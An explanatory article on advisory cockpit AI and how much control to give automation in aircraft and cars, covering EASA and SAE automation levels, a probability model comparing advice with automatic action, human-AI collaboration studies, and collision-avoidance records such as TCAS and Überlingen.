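# Cockpit AI that advises pilots, and how much control to give AI in aircraft and cars

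## What an advisory cockpit AI does, and the steps between advice and control

An advisory cockpit AI is software that follows a flight, works out what the crew could do next and presents the result to the pilots on a screen or by voice. It has no connection to the controls, so its output affects the flight only if a pilot acts on it, whereas an autopilot moves the control surfaces itself. In general, an advisory system informs or recommends but cannot operate the aircraft or vehicle. It therefore has no authority, which is defined here as what a system may do without a person's agreement.

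A program that can work out the best airport for an emergency landing could also fly the aircraft there with some extra wiring. Several steps separate those two designs, and aviation and the car industry each have a scale for them.

### An engine failure with three airports in reach

Suppose a twin-engined airliner is two hours into its flight when the right engine fails. The crew can't continue to the planned destination and must divert, which means landing somewhere else. Three airports are in reach, and an imagined assistant puts this comparison on a screen between the pilots (the figures are invented):

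| | Airport A | Airport B | Airport C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 18 minutes | 31 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Runway length | 2,100 m, wet | 3,000 m, dry | 3,600 m, dry |
| Landing distance needed | 1,900 m | 1,600 m | 1,600 m |
| Weather | Low cloud, gusty crosswind | Clear | Clear now, fog forecast |
| Fuel left on landing | 5.9 tonnes | 5.4 tonnes | 4.5 tonnes |

The assistant adds a short note below the table. Airport B has a large runway margin and steady weather. Airport A is 13 minutes closer, but with a wet surface its runway leaves only 200 metres to spare. The fog forecast for C is 40 minutes old. US rules tell the crew of a twin-engined airliner with a failed engine to land at the suitable airport they can reach soonest, so the choice between A and B depends on whether A counts as suitable. The pilots make that judgment using the information the assistant supplies.

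The assistant also helps with emergency checklists, but it cannot move a switch. It brings up the right checklist, keeps the pilots' place when a radio call interrupts them, and highlights any step that changes the landing, such as a flap setting that increases the stopping distance.

Pilots have asked for something close to this. *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, by Würfel, Djartov and colleagues, draws on interviews with pilots and videos of simulated emergencies to argue for an AI decision aid in airliner cockpits. The crews wanted support when workload is high, above all with decisions. The case that stood out was having to pick an alternate airport abruptly after a technical failure or a change at the destination. They wanted better information, a better analysis of the situation and help generating options, but their list did not include having the system make the choice.

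### The crew and the automation they already have

An airliner has a captain, who commands the aircraft, and a first officer. Either can be the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, while the other is the pilot monitoring, who checks, communicates and runs checklists. They can swap these roles between flights or during one. After the engine failure, the pilot flying keeps the aircraft stable while the pilot monitoring works through the checklist and talks to air traffic control. They discuss the diversion, and the captain makes the final decision. Without the assistant, the pilot monitoring would have to do most of its work, such as collecting weather reports and calculating landing distances, alongside these other tasks.

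Three kinds of automation already help them:

- The autopilot holds the heading, altitude or route that the pilots have selected. It doesn't choose any of them.
- The flight management system stores the route, predicts time and fuel along it, and feeds steering commands to the autopilot. Many versions can list nearby airports with the time and fuel to each.
- Warning systems detect particular dangers, such as an engine fault, rising terrain or another aircraft on a collision course, and alert the crew. Some also display the matching checklist or call out a manoeuvre.

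Parts of the comparison table exist in today's cockpits. The assistant would combine them and add the current weather and the effect of this failure on this landing. Crews now do this largely in their heads and on a tablet.

### Four stages that designers can automate separately

It is tempting to ask whether the assistant is more or less automated than the autopilot, but the two automate different things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They split a task into four stages, modelled on the way people process information, and a designer can set the degree of automation for each stage from low to high. In the diversion the stages look like this:

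- **Information acquisition** is sensing and registering data. Here it means pulling in weather reports, runway details, fuel readings and fault messages.
- **Information analysis** covers inference and the work of holding facts in mind together, such as calculating the landing distance on one engine or estimating whether the fog will reach Airport C before the aircraft does.
- **Decision-making** is selecting among the alternatives, in this case A, B or C.
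- **Action implementation** is carrying out the choice: entering the new route, turning, descending, configuring the aircraft to land.

The autopilot automates much of the fourth stage, carrying out actions, and leaves the third, choosing them, to the pilots. The assistant, by contrast, does nearly all the gathering and analysis of information and gives some help with the choice, but carries out no actions.

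The line between analysis and decision is less clear than the list suggests. Suppose the software drops every airport with less than 300 metres of runway to spare. Airport A then never appears on the screen, and the pilots choose between B and C without knowing that a closer option existed. Nobody gave the software authority to decide, but a filter in the analysis stage has determined part of the decision. Parasuraman and his co-authors also stressed that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. With the assistant, the pilot monitoring spends less time collecting facts and more time judging whether the software has collected the right ones.

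### From showing data to acting alone

The four stages describe what kind of work a machine does. A different scale describes how much say the human keeps over the result. Researchers have used versions of it since the 1970s, some with as many as ten steps, and five are enough here:

1. **Show data.** The screen lists the facts about each airport in no order of preference.
2. **Recommend.** The system puts Airport B at the top and gives reasons. The pilots enter the new route themselves, or pick another airport.
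3. **Act if the pilot agrees.** The system proposes B. When a pilot presses "accept", it loads the route and turns the aircraft.
4. **Act unless the pilot objects.** The system announces a turn towards B in thirty seconds and makes the turn if nobody cancels it.
5. **Act alone.** The system turns towards B without asking.

Steps 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the pilots don't respond. Two pilots busy with an engine failure may well not answer a message. At step 3 the aircraft then stays on its course, while at step 4 it turns. The system gains authority at step 4 because it can act without anyone's agreement.

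In the move from step 2 to step 3, a pilot still makes every decision, but the software now needs a working connection to the aircraft's systems. A system at step 3 is therefore no longer advisory, even though it has no authority. A fault could in principle send a command that no pilot had approved, and a pilot could press "accept" out of habit. At step 2, a faulty recommendation can do harm only if a pilot acts on it.

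### EASA's levels for aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, has its own scale for AI. EASA's March 2024 concept paper, published as guidance for developers of machine-learning systems, builds on the four stages and sets out six sublevels, from 1A to 3B. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or having any link to a decision. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the diversion.

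| EASA level | What the system does | Authority of the human user | In the diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses data in the background | No direct user | Files engine-sensor readings that the crew never see |
| 1A: human augmentation | Supports gathering and analysis | Full | Lists airports with weather, runway and fuel |
| 1B: human assistance | Supports the choice | Full | Recommends Airport B |
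| 2A: human-AI cooperation | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full | Flies to B after the crew choose it |
| 2B: human-AI collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | Starts the diversion and shares out tasks with the pilot |
| 3A: safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts; a human can override it when alerted | Limited | Diverts while a person on the ground watches for alerts |
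| 3B: non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts with no human involved | Not applicable | Diverts with nobody overseeing it |

The imagined assistant belongs at Level 1B because it helps the user select a course of action. Level 1A covers systems that only sort, combine or even predict information. EASA classes a system as 1B even when it presents only some of the possible alternatives, so the filter that hid Airport A would count as decision support.

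The assistant would move to Level 2 if it also carried out the diversion once the crew had chosen it. EASA places a system at 2A when it implements a course of action automatically, "even when the decision is taken by the end user", and gives the example of an assistant that configures the aircraft for its approach. Similarly, an assistant that displays the checklist step for shutting off fuel to the dead engine is at Level 1, but it would be at Level 2 if it closed the valve after a pilot said yes. The user has "full" authority in both cases, but at Level 2 the system carries out the action. This is also the difference between steps 2 and 3 above.

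Some designs are hard to classify. Suppose the assistant wrote a draft route into the flight management system for a pilot to check and activate. By analogy with one of EASA's examples of Level 1B, a suggested radio frequency that the pilot confirms or amends, this would stay at Level 1. But EASA's text is not entirely consistent. It describes Level 1B as leaving implementation solely to the user, then adds in a note that a Level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically, depending on how the operator uses it. An applicant in doubt has to assume the higher level. The imagined assistant avoids the problem because it has no link to the flight management system, so a pilot types the route in.

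Level 2 also covers more than systems that act if the pilot agrees. At Level 2A, a system may decide for itself whether to continue a landing or go around at the last decision point, as long as the pilot can monitor and overrule it. EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that talks with the human pilot in a reduced-crew aircraft and reassigns tasks between the two of them during the flight. A system that acts unless the pilot objects could be 2A or 2B, depending on how much it decides for itself.

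A system's most advanced function sets its EASA level, however rarely that function is used. An assistant that gave advice on every flight and could also carry out a diversion would be a Level 2 system on every flight, even if it diverted only once in ten years. The scale is guidance for now because EASA's AI rules are still proposals. The draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the guidance to Level 3.

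### The SAE levels for driving

Carmakers use a different scale, and its level numbers do not correspond to EASA's. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016, defines the levels by who performs the "dynamic driving task", which means steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it.

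- **SAE Level 0, no driving automation.** The driver does all of it, even in a car with automatic emergency braking.
- **SAE Level 1, driver assistance.** The system continuously handles either steering or speed, and the driver does the rest.
- **SAE Level 2, partial driving automation.** The system handles both steering and speed. The driver watches the road and supervises.
- **SAE Level 3, conditional driving automation.** The system does the whole task under set conditions, such as motorway traffic jams. A person must be ready to take over when it asks.
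- **SAE Level 4, high driving automation.** The system does the whole task under set conditions and also deals with its own failures, so nobody needs to step in.
- **SAE Level 5, full driving automation.** The system does the same wherever and whenever a human driver could manage.

A diversion adviser doesn't really fit on SAE International's scale of driving automation. The scale leaves out systems that only inform, alert or warn the driver, because they don't take over any of the driving. The definition of the driving task in *J3016* (2021) also excludes the choice of destination. The cockpit assistant helps choose a destination and leaves the flying to the pilots, whereas an SAE Level 4 taxi does all the driving to a place the passenger has chosen. EASA's scale can describe the assistant because it counts decision support as a kind of automation.

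Unlike an EASA level, an SAE level applies to whichever feature is switched on at the moment, so one car can move between levels during a single trip. "Level 2" is especially easy to misread. In SAE's scheme it means the car continuously controls steering and speed while the driver supervises, but in EASA's it can mean no more than setting the flaps once a pilot has agreed.

### Systems that companies and laboratories are building

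Several current projects resemble the imagined assistant. One is FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish firm Kairós Aeroespacial, which helps crews organise information, compare options and spot uncertainty. Its name comes from a decision routine that airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in an EASA competition in September 2026. Kairós describes the pilot as the decision-maker, which would put the product around Level 1B.

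In May 2026, Airbus signed an agreement with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. The first applications are to be documentation and pilot assistance, according to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*. Researchers at MIT have a prototype called Air-Guardian that tracks a pilot's eyes and, according to MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*, assists when the pilot's attention wavers.

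*AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) reports that more than a dozen companies are working on AI products for the cockpit. Some are developing systems for airliners and other large transport aircraft or for the military, but much of the work is in general aviation, which includes most small private aircraft. Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to detect collision hazards. Merlin Pilot's developer plans to introduce it as a virtual safety pilot and later have it fly the aircraft autonomously.

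## Deciding which functions should advise and which should act

The imagined assistant has no authority, but it has several functions, and a designer could give some of them more authority than others. Opening a checklist on a screen is much less risky than cutting off the fuel to an engine. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, noted that engineers had recognised this kind of design problem more than 60 years earlier and had made little progress on it since.

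### Five questions about each function

A designer can take the functions one at a time and ask the same questions about each.

1. How much time is there, compared with the time a person needs? A pilot has to notice the message, understand it, agree with it and then move a control. A driver needs a second or more just to brake for something unexpected, and two pilots in the middle of a radio call may need half a minute. If the danger arrives sooner than that, advice is useless.
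2. What does the pilot know that the system doesn't? Pilots can smell smoke, see the cloud ahead and hear from the cabin crew that a passenger is having a heart attack.
3. How often does each of them make mistakes? The figure that matters is the error rate in the situations where the crew would use the function. A program with an excellent record on ordinary diversions may do badly when volcanic ash has closed half the airports in a region.
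4. Can the crew reverse the action? A pilot can delete a route in seconds, and can turn back from a wrong heading at the cost of some time and fuel. Nobody can refill a fire extinguisher that has just emptied itself into the wrong engine.
5. Is the pilot able to respond? A pilot may be unconscious, or so overloaded that the message goes unread.

It is easy to overestimate how much a person and an AI add to each other's knowledge. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) modelled a person who has some information, receives an AI's recommendation and then decides. In their model, the benefit of the recommendation is the value of the information it adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for using the recommendation badly.

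The penalty comes from double counting. Suppose the captain rates Airport C lower after reading its fog forecast, and the assistant then ranks C last because of the same forecast. If the captain treats the ranking as a second opinion, a single 40-minute-old forecast has counted twice. In the model, a person whose information overlaps heavily with the AI's can do worse with the advice than without it, even though the AI's information is good.

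### Comparing advice with automatic action

Some simple probability shows how these answers fit together. Take a situation that calls for a response, and a system that has picked one. Three probabilities matter:

- *q* is the chance that the system's choice is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that the pilot catches a wrong choice.
- *r* is the chance that the pilot rejects a right choice or acts on it too late.

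A system that acts alone fails whenever its choice is wrong, so its failure rate is *q*. A system that advises can fail in two ways. Its choice may be wrong and the pilot may not notice, which has probability *q*(1 − *d*). Or its choice may be right and the pilot may reject it or respond too late, which has probability (1 − *q*)*r*. Adding these gives

failure rate with advice = *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*r*

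Advice is safer when this total is less than *q*, which simplifies to

*qd* > (1 − *q*)*r*

The left side is the rate at which pilots prevent failures, and the right side is the rate at which they introduce new ones. Pilots who have information the system lacks have a higher *d*. Short deadlines and heavy workload raise *r*. If the pilot is unconscious, *d* is 0 and *r* is 1, so advice fails every time.

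In an example with invented numbers, the assistant picks the wrong airport in 2% of emergencies. The pilots catch 70% of those errors, but they also reject, or act too late on, 1% of the good recommendations. The advisory system then fails in 1.58% of emergencies (0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.01), compared with 2% for a system that acts alone.

If the developers improve the software until it is wrong only 0.2% of the time and the pilots stay the same, advice fails about 1.06% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the software acting alone. The pilots now introduce about seven failures for every one they prevent. The two arrangements fail equally often when the software's error rate, *q*, equals *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is about 1.4% here. Below that rate, the software fails less often alone.

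Amin and colleagues found a similar reversal in their model. When the person and the AI have little information in common, a person with AI advice does best until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. When their information overlaps heavily, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In every case, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

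The calculation depends on some assumptions:

- Every failure is equally costly.
- Catching a wrong choice always leads to a safe outcome. In reality, a crew that rightly rejects Airport A could go on to pick somewhere worse.
- The system carries out its choices perfectly. A fault in the link to the controls would add failures to the automatic design that an advisory system can't have.
- The pilots' *d* and *r* don't change as the software improves.

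The last of these is doubtful, because people tend to check a system less once they have seen it get hundreds of cases right. If *d* fell from 0.7 to 0.3, advice would fail 2.38% of the time with the original 2% machine, and letting the machine act alone would be safer. Measuring *q* for rare emergencies is also hard. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is below 0.2%, a developer would need about 1,500 independent test cases with no errors.

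### Unequal losses and false alarms

Some failures are much worse than others. Let *W* be the loss when a wrong action goes ahead, and *R* the loss when the pilot rejects or delays a right one. Advice now has the lower expected loss when

*qdW* > (1 − *q*)*rR*

With the 0.2% machine, advice is better if *W* is more than about seven times *R*. Engine shutdown easily meets that condition. Cutting the fuel to the only working engine leaves the aircraft with no thrust, whereas cutting it to the failed engine half a minute late usually does little harm. So even a very reliable machine may do better as an adviser for this function.

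The formula also covers only real emergencies. Most of the time nothing is wrong, and a system with the authority to act can do harm by intervening anyway. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in 2023 into reports that Daimler trucks had braked automatically for no good reason. Its file lists 347 incidents, including 24 crashes or fires, and 8 injuries.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed an expected-value test that accounts for such false alarms. It compares how well a human and a machine detect failures, using each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, how good or bad each outcome would be, and how often failures happen.

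That last number can dominate the result. Suppose a certain emergency happens once in 100,000 flights and an automatic system intervenes needlessly once in 1,000, so there are 100 needless interventions for every real emergency. Suppose also that an advisory version would let the pilots stop 90 of them. With the 0.2% machine and equal losses, advice adds about 0.0086 failures per real emergency. Preventing those 90 interventions outweighs this if more than about one in 10,500 of them would have ended as badly as a failure in a real emergency. But frequent false alarms also count against advice, because a crew that has heard a hundred useless warnings will be slower to believe the real one, which raises *r*.

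### The pilots' case for advice only

In their 2025 joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) call for AI systems that present options to the pilot, "never a fixed outcome". The system should show how it selected the options and its level of confidence in them. The pilot chooses one, or none, and starts any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that uses an AI system's output.

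Read strictly, this would rule out an assistant that displayed only Airport B but allow a ranked comparison. It seems to allow a system that acts when the pilot presses "accept", because the pilot has then started the action. It excludes one that turns the aircraft unless somebody objects.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on EASA's proposed AI rules, reports that ECA has also objected to parts of EASA's approach. The association wants humans to remain the sole decision-making authority and cautions against any framework that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. In the same article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA doesn't expect approvals for Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. If that is right, developers who want a certified product before then will have to build an adviser anyway.

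ECA and IFALPA argue partly that, outside the conditions its designers planned for, an AI system may stop responding or invent a solution without making this clear, whereas an experienced pilot can improvise. In the formula, *q* may rise sharply in a strange emergency while the pilot still has a decent chance of noticing the error. This is a good reason to keep novel decisions with the crew, but the argument is weaker for a narrow task that developers can test thoroughly.

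### Who is responsible when advice goes wrong

The associations' other main argument is about responsibility. If a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear which of them is liable. ECA and IFALPA warn that people might then try to shift liability away from themselves instead of seeking the best outcome. They argue that as long as pilots are accountable for what happens, they need matching control and understanding. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed the crew.

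US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, notes that courts have consistently upheld this, even as automation has taken over much of the control. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

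One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. French investigators cited the aircraft's feedback to the pilots, training, and the crew's responses, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Operators don't always get the blame. After a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. The machine's operators had no way to see that it had malfunctioned. Elish is writing about how the public perceives blame, so her argument doesn't settle who would win in court.

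Her argument supports giving pilots real control, which calling a system advisory doesn't guarantee. If a pilot gets one recommendation, forty seconds to decide and no view of the underlying data, the pilot is formally in charge but could easily take the blame for the software's mistake.

Rejecting advice carries a legal risk too, at least in medicine. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, ran an experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy. In the story, an AI tool recommended a standard or non-standard dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, whether other reasonably careful doctors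 could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended standard care, the Americans gave the doctor who accepted the advice an average reasonableness rating of 5.45, and the doctor who rejected it 4.74. Both German groups also rated accepting as more reasonable. When the AI recommended non-standard care, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting about the same.

If people judge pilots similarly, a captain who rejects a textbook recommendation and then has an accident will look worse than one who followed it. That pressure might stop some pilots from rejecting good advice, but it might also discourage them from challenging bad advice, which would lower both *r* and *d*. Ratings of a fictional doctor are only a rough guide to what a court would decide about a real pilot.

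### When a human veto makes things worse

The strongest objection to an advice-only rule is that people can die when a machine has to wait for a person who is slower or less reliable than it is. The best evidence comes from cars, because manufacturers have sold some that only warn the driver of a likely collision and others that also brake automatically.

PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, combined equipment records for about 47 million vehicles with police crash reports from 13 US states. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) estimated that warnings alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16%, while warnings with automatic braking reduced them by 49%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) found a smaller gap, with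 reductions of 27% for warnings and 50% for automatic braking.

Lane-keeping systems follow the same pattern with smaller effects. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that lane-departure warnings alone had no significant effect on crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, while warnings combined with steering assistance reduced them by 5.3%. It also found that automatic braking had improved, reducing front-to-rear crashes by 44% in older generations and 53% in newer ones.

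A weakness of these studies is that the PARTS data show which features each car had when it left the factory, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash. If drivers switch off warnings more often than automatic braking, part of the gap comes from that and not from slow reactions.

The evidence for automatic braking is strong. But a driver about to crash has a second or two to react, may be looking elsewhere and usually has one obvious response, while a crew choosing between airports has minutes and several reasonable options. The car results are therefore more relevant to aircraft systems that prevent imminent collisions than to those that advise crews on where to divert.

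People can also make things worse when they have plenty of time. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the human-AI systems studied. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI to begin with, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

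Two of the tasks they discuss show the difference. In each, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, people fixed more of the AI's errors than they introduced, for a net gain of 17 percentage points. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more than they fixed and lost 4 points.

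Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this was only a correlation. In the cockpit, that division would have the software calculate landing distances and the crew judge whether a wet runway with 200 metres to spare is acceptable.

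People might use AI advice better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most of the studies gave people little chance to learn, for example from feedback on how their decisions turned out. There was tentative evidence that studies with this feedback had better results. Explaining the AI's advice was associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. Airlines could provide such feedback in simulators, but real flights rarely will, because a crew that lands safely at Airport B never finds out what would have happened at Airport A.

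There is also a compromise, which is to let the system act unless a pilot objects. Some of the failures in *r* happen because pilots reject good advice, and others because they respond too late. A countdown removes the second kind. Suppose lateness accounts for 0.8 percentage points of the 1% in the earlier example, leaving 0.2 points of active rejections. Suppose also that the time limit means pilots catch only 50% of wrong choices instead of 70%. The failure rates are then:

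| Design | Machine wrong 2% of the time | Machine wrong 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | 1.58% | 1.06% |
| Act unless the pilot objects | 1.20% | 0.30% |
| Act alone | 2.00% | 0.20% |

With these numbers, the countdown works best for the weaker machine and nearly as well as acting alone for the stronger one. However, it gives the system authority, which the pilots' associations oppose, and it needs a link to the controls.

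### Four functions of the assistant

The table applies the five questions to three things the assistant could do and one that a designer might be tempted to add. The answers are judgments that a real project would need to test.

| | Recommend an airport | Open the matching checklist | Shut off fuel to the failed engine | Start a diversion if neither pilot responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually minutes | Seconds to a minute | Seconds to minutes | Usually minutes |
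| What only the pilots know | Conditions on board, what they can see, what controllers have told them | Unusual sounds or smells | How the aircraft feels and responds | Nothing they can act on |
| Who makes fewer mistakes | Software on calculations, crew on suitability | Probably software, for faults it recognises | Unclear | Software, since the pilots can't act |
| Can the crew reverse it? | Yes, until fuel runs low | Yes, immediately | Perhaps, but a restart takes time and can fail | Only if a pilot recovers |
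| Can the pilots respond? | Yes | Yes, but they are busy | Yes | No |
| Decision | Advise | Act, on the screen only | Advise | Act, in a separate system |

Whether the assistant should advise or act on the choice of airport depends on how long the crew waits. As the aircraft burns fuel, fewer airports remain within reach and a wrong turn becomes harder to correct. The assistant should therefore show how long the crew can still reach each airport, which keeps the decision with them and makes a late response less likely.

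The checklist can open automatically because opening it moves nothing on the aircraft and a pilot can close it at once. The main danger is that a busy crew follows the wrong checklist without noticing. Keeping the original fault message next to the checklist can help them catch the mistake.

Fuel shutoff is a harder case because people get it wrong too. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the working engine and crashed near Kegworth in England. The assistant could help by highlighting the engine whose readings show the fault before a pilot moves the switch. This check works better if the pilot also looks at the engine instruments, because a pilot who relies only on the assistant's summary could repeat its error. The severe consequences of a wrong shutdown are still a reason to leave the action to the pilot.

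If neither pilot can respond, advice is useless, and even a fairly unreliable automatic system is better than none. That is the reasoning behind emergency landing systems such as Garmin's Autoland. The difficulty is that the system may raise a false alarm when two pilots ignore a message because they are dealing with an engine failure, mistaking this for both having passed out. It would need to try several times to get a response before turning the aircraft, and pilots would need an easy way to cancel. It should also be separate from the assistant, because building it in would take the whole product out of EASA's Level 1.

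## What aircraft systems that command or take control have shown

Some aircraft already carry systems that order pilots to act or that move the controls directly. Four of these systems have service records worth studying. The records show what happens when a system conflicts with the crew and there are only seconds to act. They can't show how well a trained model would judge an emergency, because all four systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance and none uses machine learning.

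| | TCAS | Auto-GCAS | MCAS, in its first version | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airliners, business jets | Fighter jets | Boeing 737 MAX | Small private and business aircraft |
| Trigger | Another aircraft on a possible collision course | Only an immediate pull-up will miss the ground | One sensor reading that the nose is too high | A button, or signs that the pilot can't fly |
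| What it may do | Order a climb or descent | Roll upright, pull up, hand back control | Push the nose down, repeatedly | Choose an airport, fly there and land |
| How the pilot overrides it | Fly differently | Use an override control | Trim against it, or cut power to the trim motor | Disconnect the autopilot |

### TCAS orders that pilots fly late, weakly or not at all

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) dates from the 1980s. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounts that radar control from the ground had made mid-air collisions rarer but had not ended them. TCAS exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates when each will come closest. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken and displayed order such as "climb".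 When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

Pilots must obey a TCAS collision-avoidance order unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The basic system is not connected to the controls, so it can prevent a collision only if a pilot responds. *TCAS RA not followed* (Blajev and Drozdowski) estimates that the system cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about five, and by more if pilots comply better.

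In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, measured how well pilots comply with TCAS orders. In 12 months of radar recordings, covering more than nine million flight hours, they found 1,176 initial orders that lasted at least eight seconds.

The standard model of a pilot's response allows five seconds to react and then assumes a gentle acceleration of 0.25 g. At that acceleration, an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so even a textbook response isn't quite complete at the eight-second check. An aircraft that was climbing needs longer. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore scored every response twice, once against fixed thresholds and once against what the aircraft could have achieved in the time. Under the second method,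 a crew descending at 1,500 feet per minute when ordered to climb passes the eight-second check if it has slowed the descent to about 350 feet per minute.

| Orders flown correctly | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Allowing for what was achievable | 55.0% | 53.7% |

Orders to climb or descend had the worst results. Compliance with them never exceeded 33%, whichever method and time the researchers chose.

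*TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, warned that 34% of crews had manoeuvred in the direction opposite to the one ordered. This widely repeated figure comes from the fixed thresholds, which Michalski and Drozdowski suspect of over-counting. With the more forgiving method, about 5% of responses to climb and descend orders went the wrong way and around 40% went the right way but too weakly, so most of the pilots who fell short were trying to comply.

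Some pilots deliberately refuse orders from the collision-avoidance system TCAS. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA NOT FOLLOWED*, crews had not followed 15% of orders. The main reason, in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The system lacks this information, which presumably justifies some refusals. But a pilot can watch the wrong aircraft or misjudge its path, and in the radar data, vertical gaps were larger when crews followed the order. In a separate review of 90 losses of separation, EUROCONTROL put seven in the most severe class. In two of those seven, a crew hadn't followed an order, and only luck prevented a collision.

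The worked example for assigning authority assumed that pilots reject or delay 1% of good recommendations. Even the survey's figure of 15% is far higher, and it concerns an order that crews train for and have a duty to obey. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because a weak response can be enough and some orders may not have been needed.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had degraded the ground-based collision warning system. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

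Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending. The controller, who couldn't see the TCAS orders, repeated the instruction to descend. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

Germany's accident investigators named the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS order as immediate causes. They also criticised the rules for using TCAS, which were incomplete and in places contradictory. The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, and had no settled rule for choosing between them. The International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities responded by giving TCAS orders precedence over controllers' instructions (Airbus, 2023). A later version of the TCAS software was also better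 at reversing an order when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

The fix was mostly a rule for people to follow. The Air and Space Academy's *Danger of interactions between uncoordinated automated systems* notes that the airborne and ground-based warnings still work independently, with little technical synchronisation.

### Why Airbus let the autopilot fly the order

Airbus connected TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, to the autopilot. It explains that crews sometimes don't follow TCAS instructions, and that others manoeuvre too weakly or too hard. Manoeuvring too hard can throw people around the cabin or take the aircraft towards another aircraft's altitude.

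If the autopilot is on when the order arrives, it flies the climb or descent while the crew monitors, and the pilot can override it, according to FlightGlobal. If the autopilot is off, guidance bars on the pilot's display show the manoeuvre, and the pilot only has to keep them centred, according to Botargues in *AIRBUS AP/FD TCAS MODE*. So whether the function flies the manoeuvre or advises the pilot depends on who was already flying.

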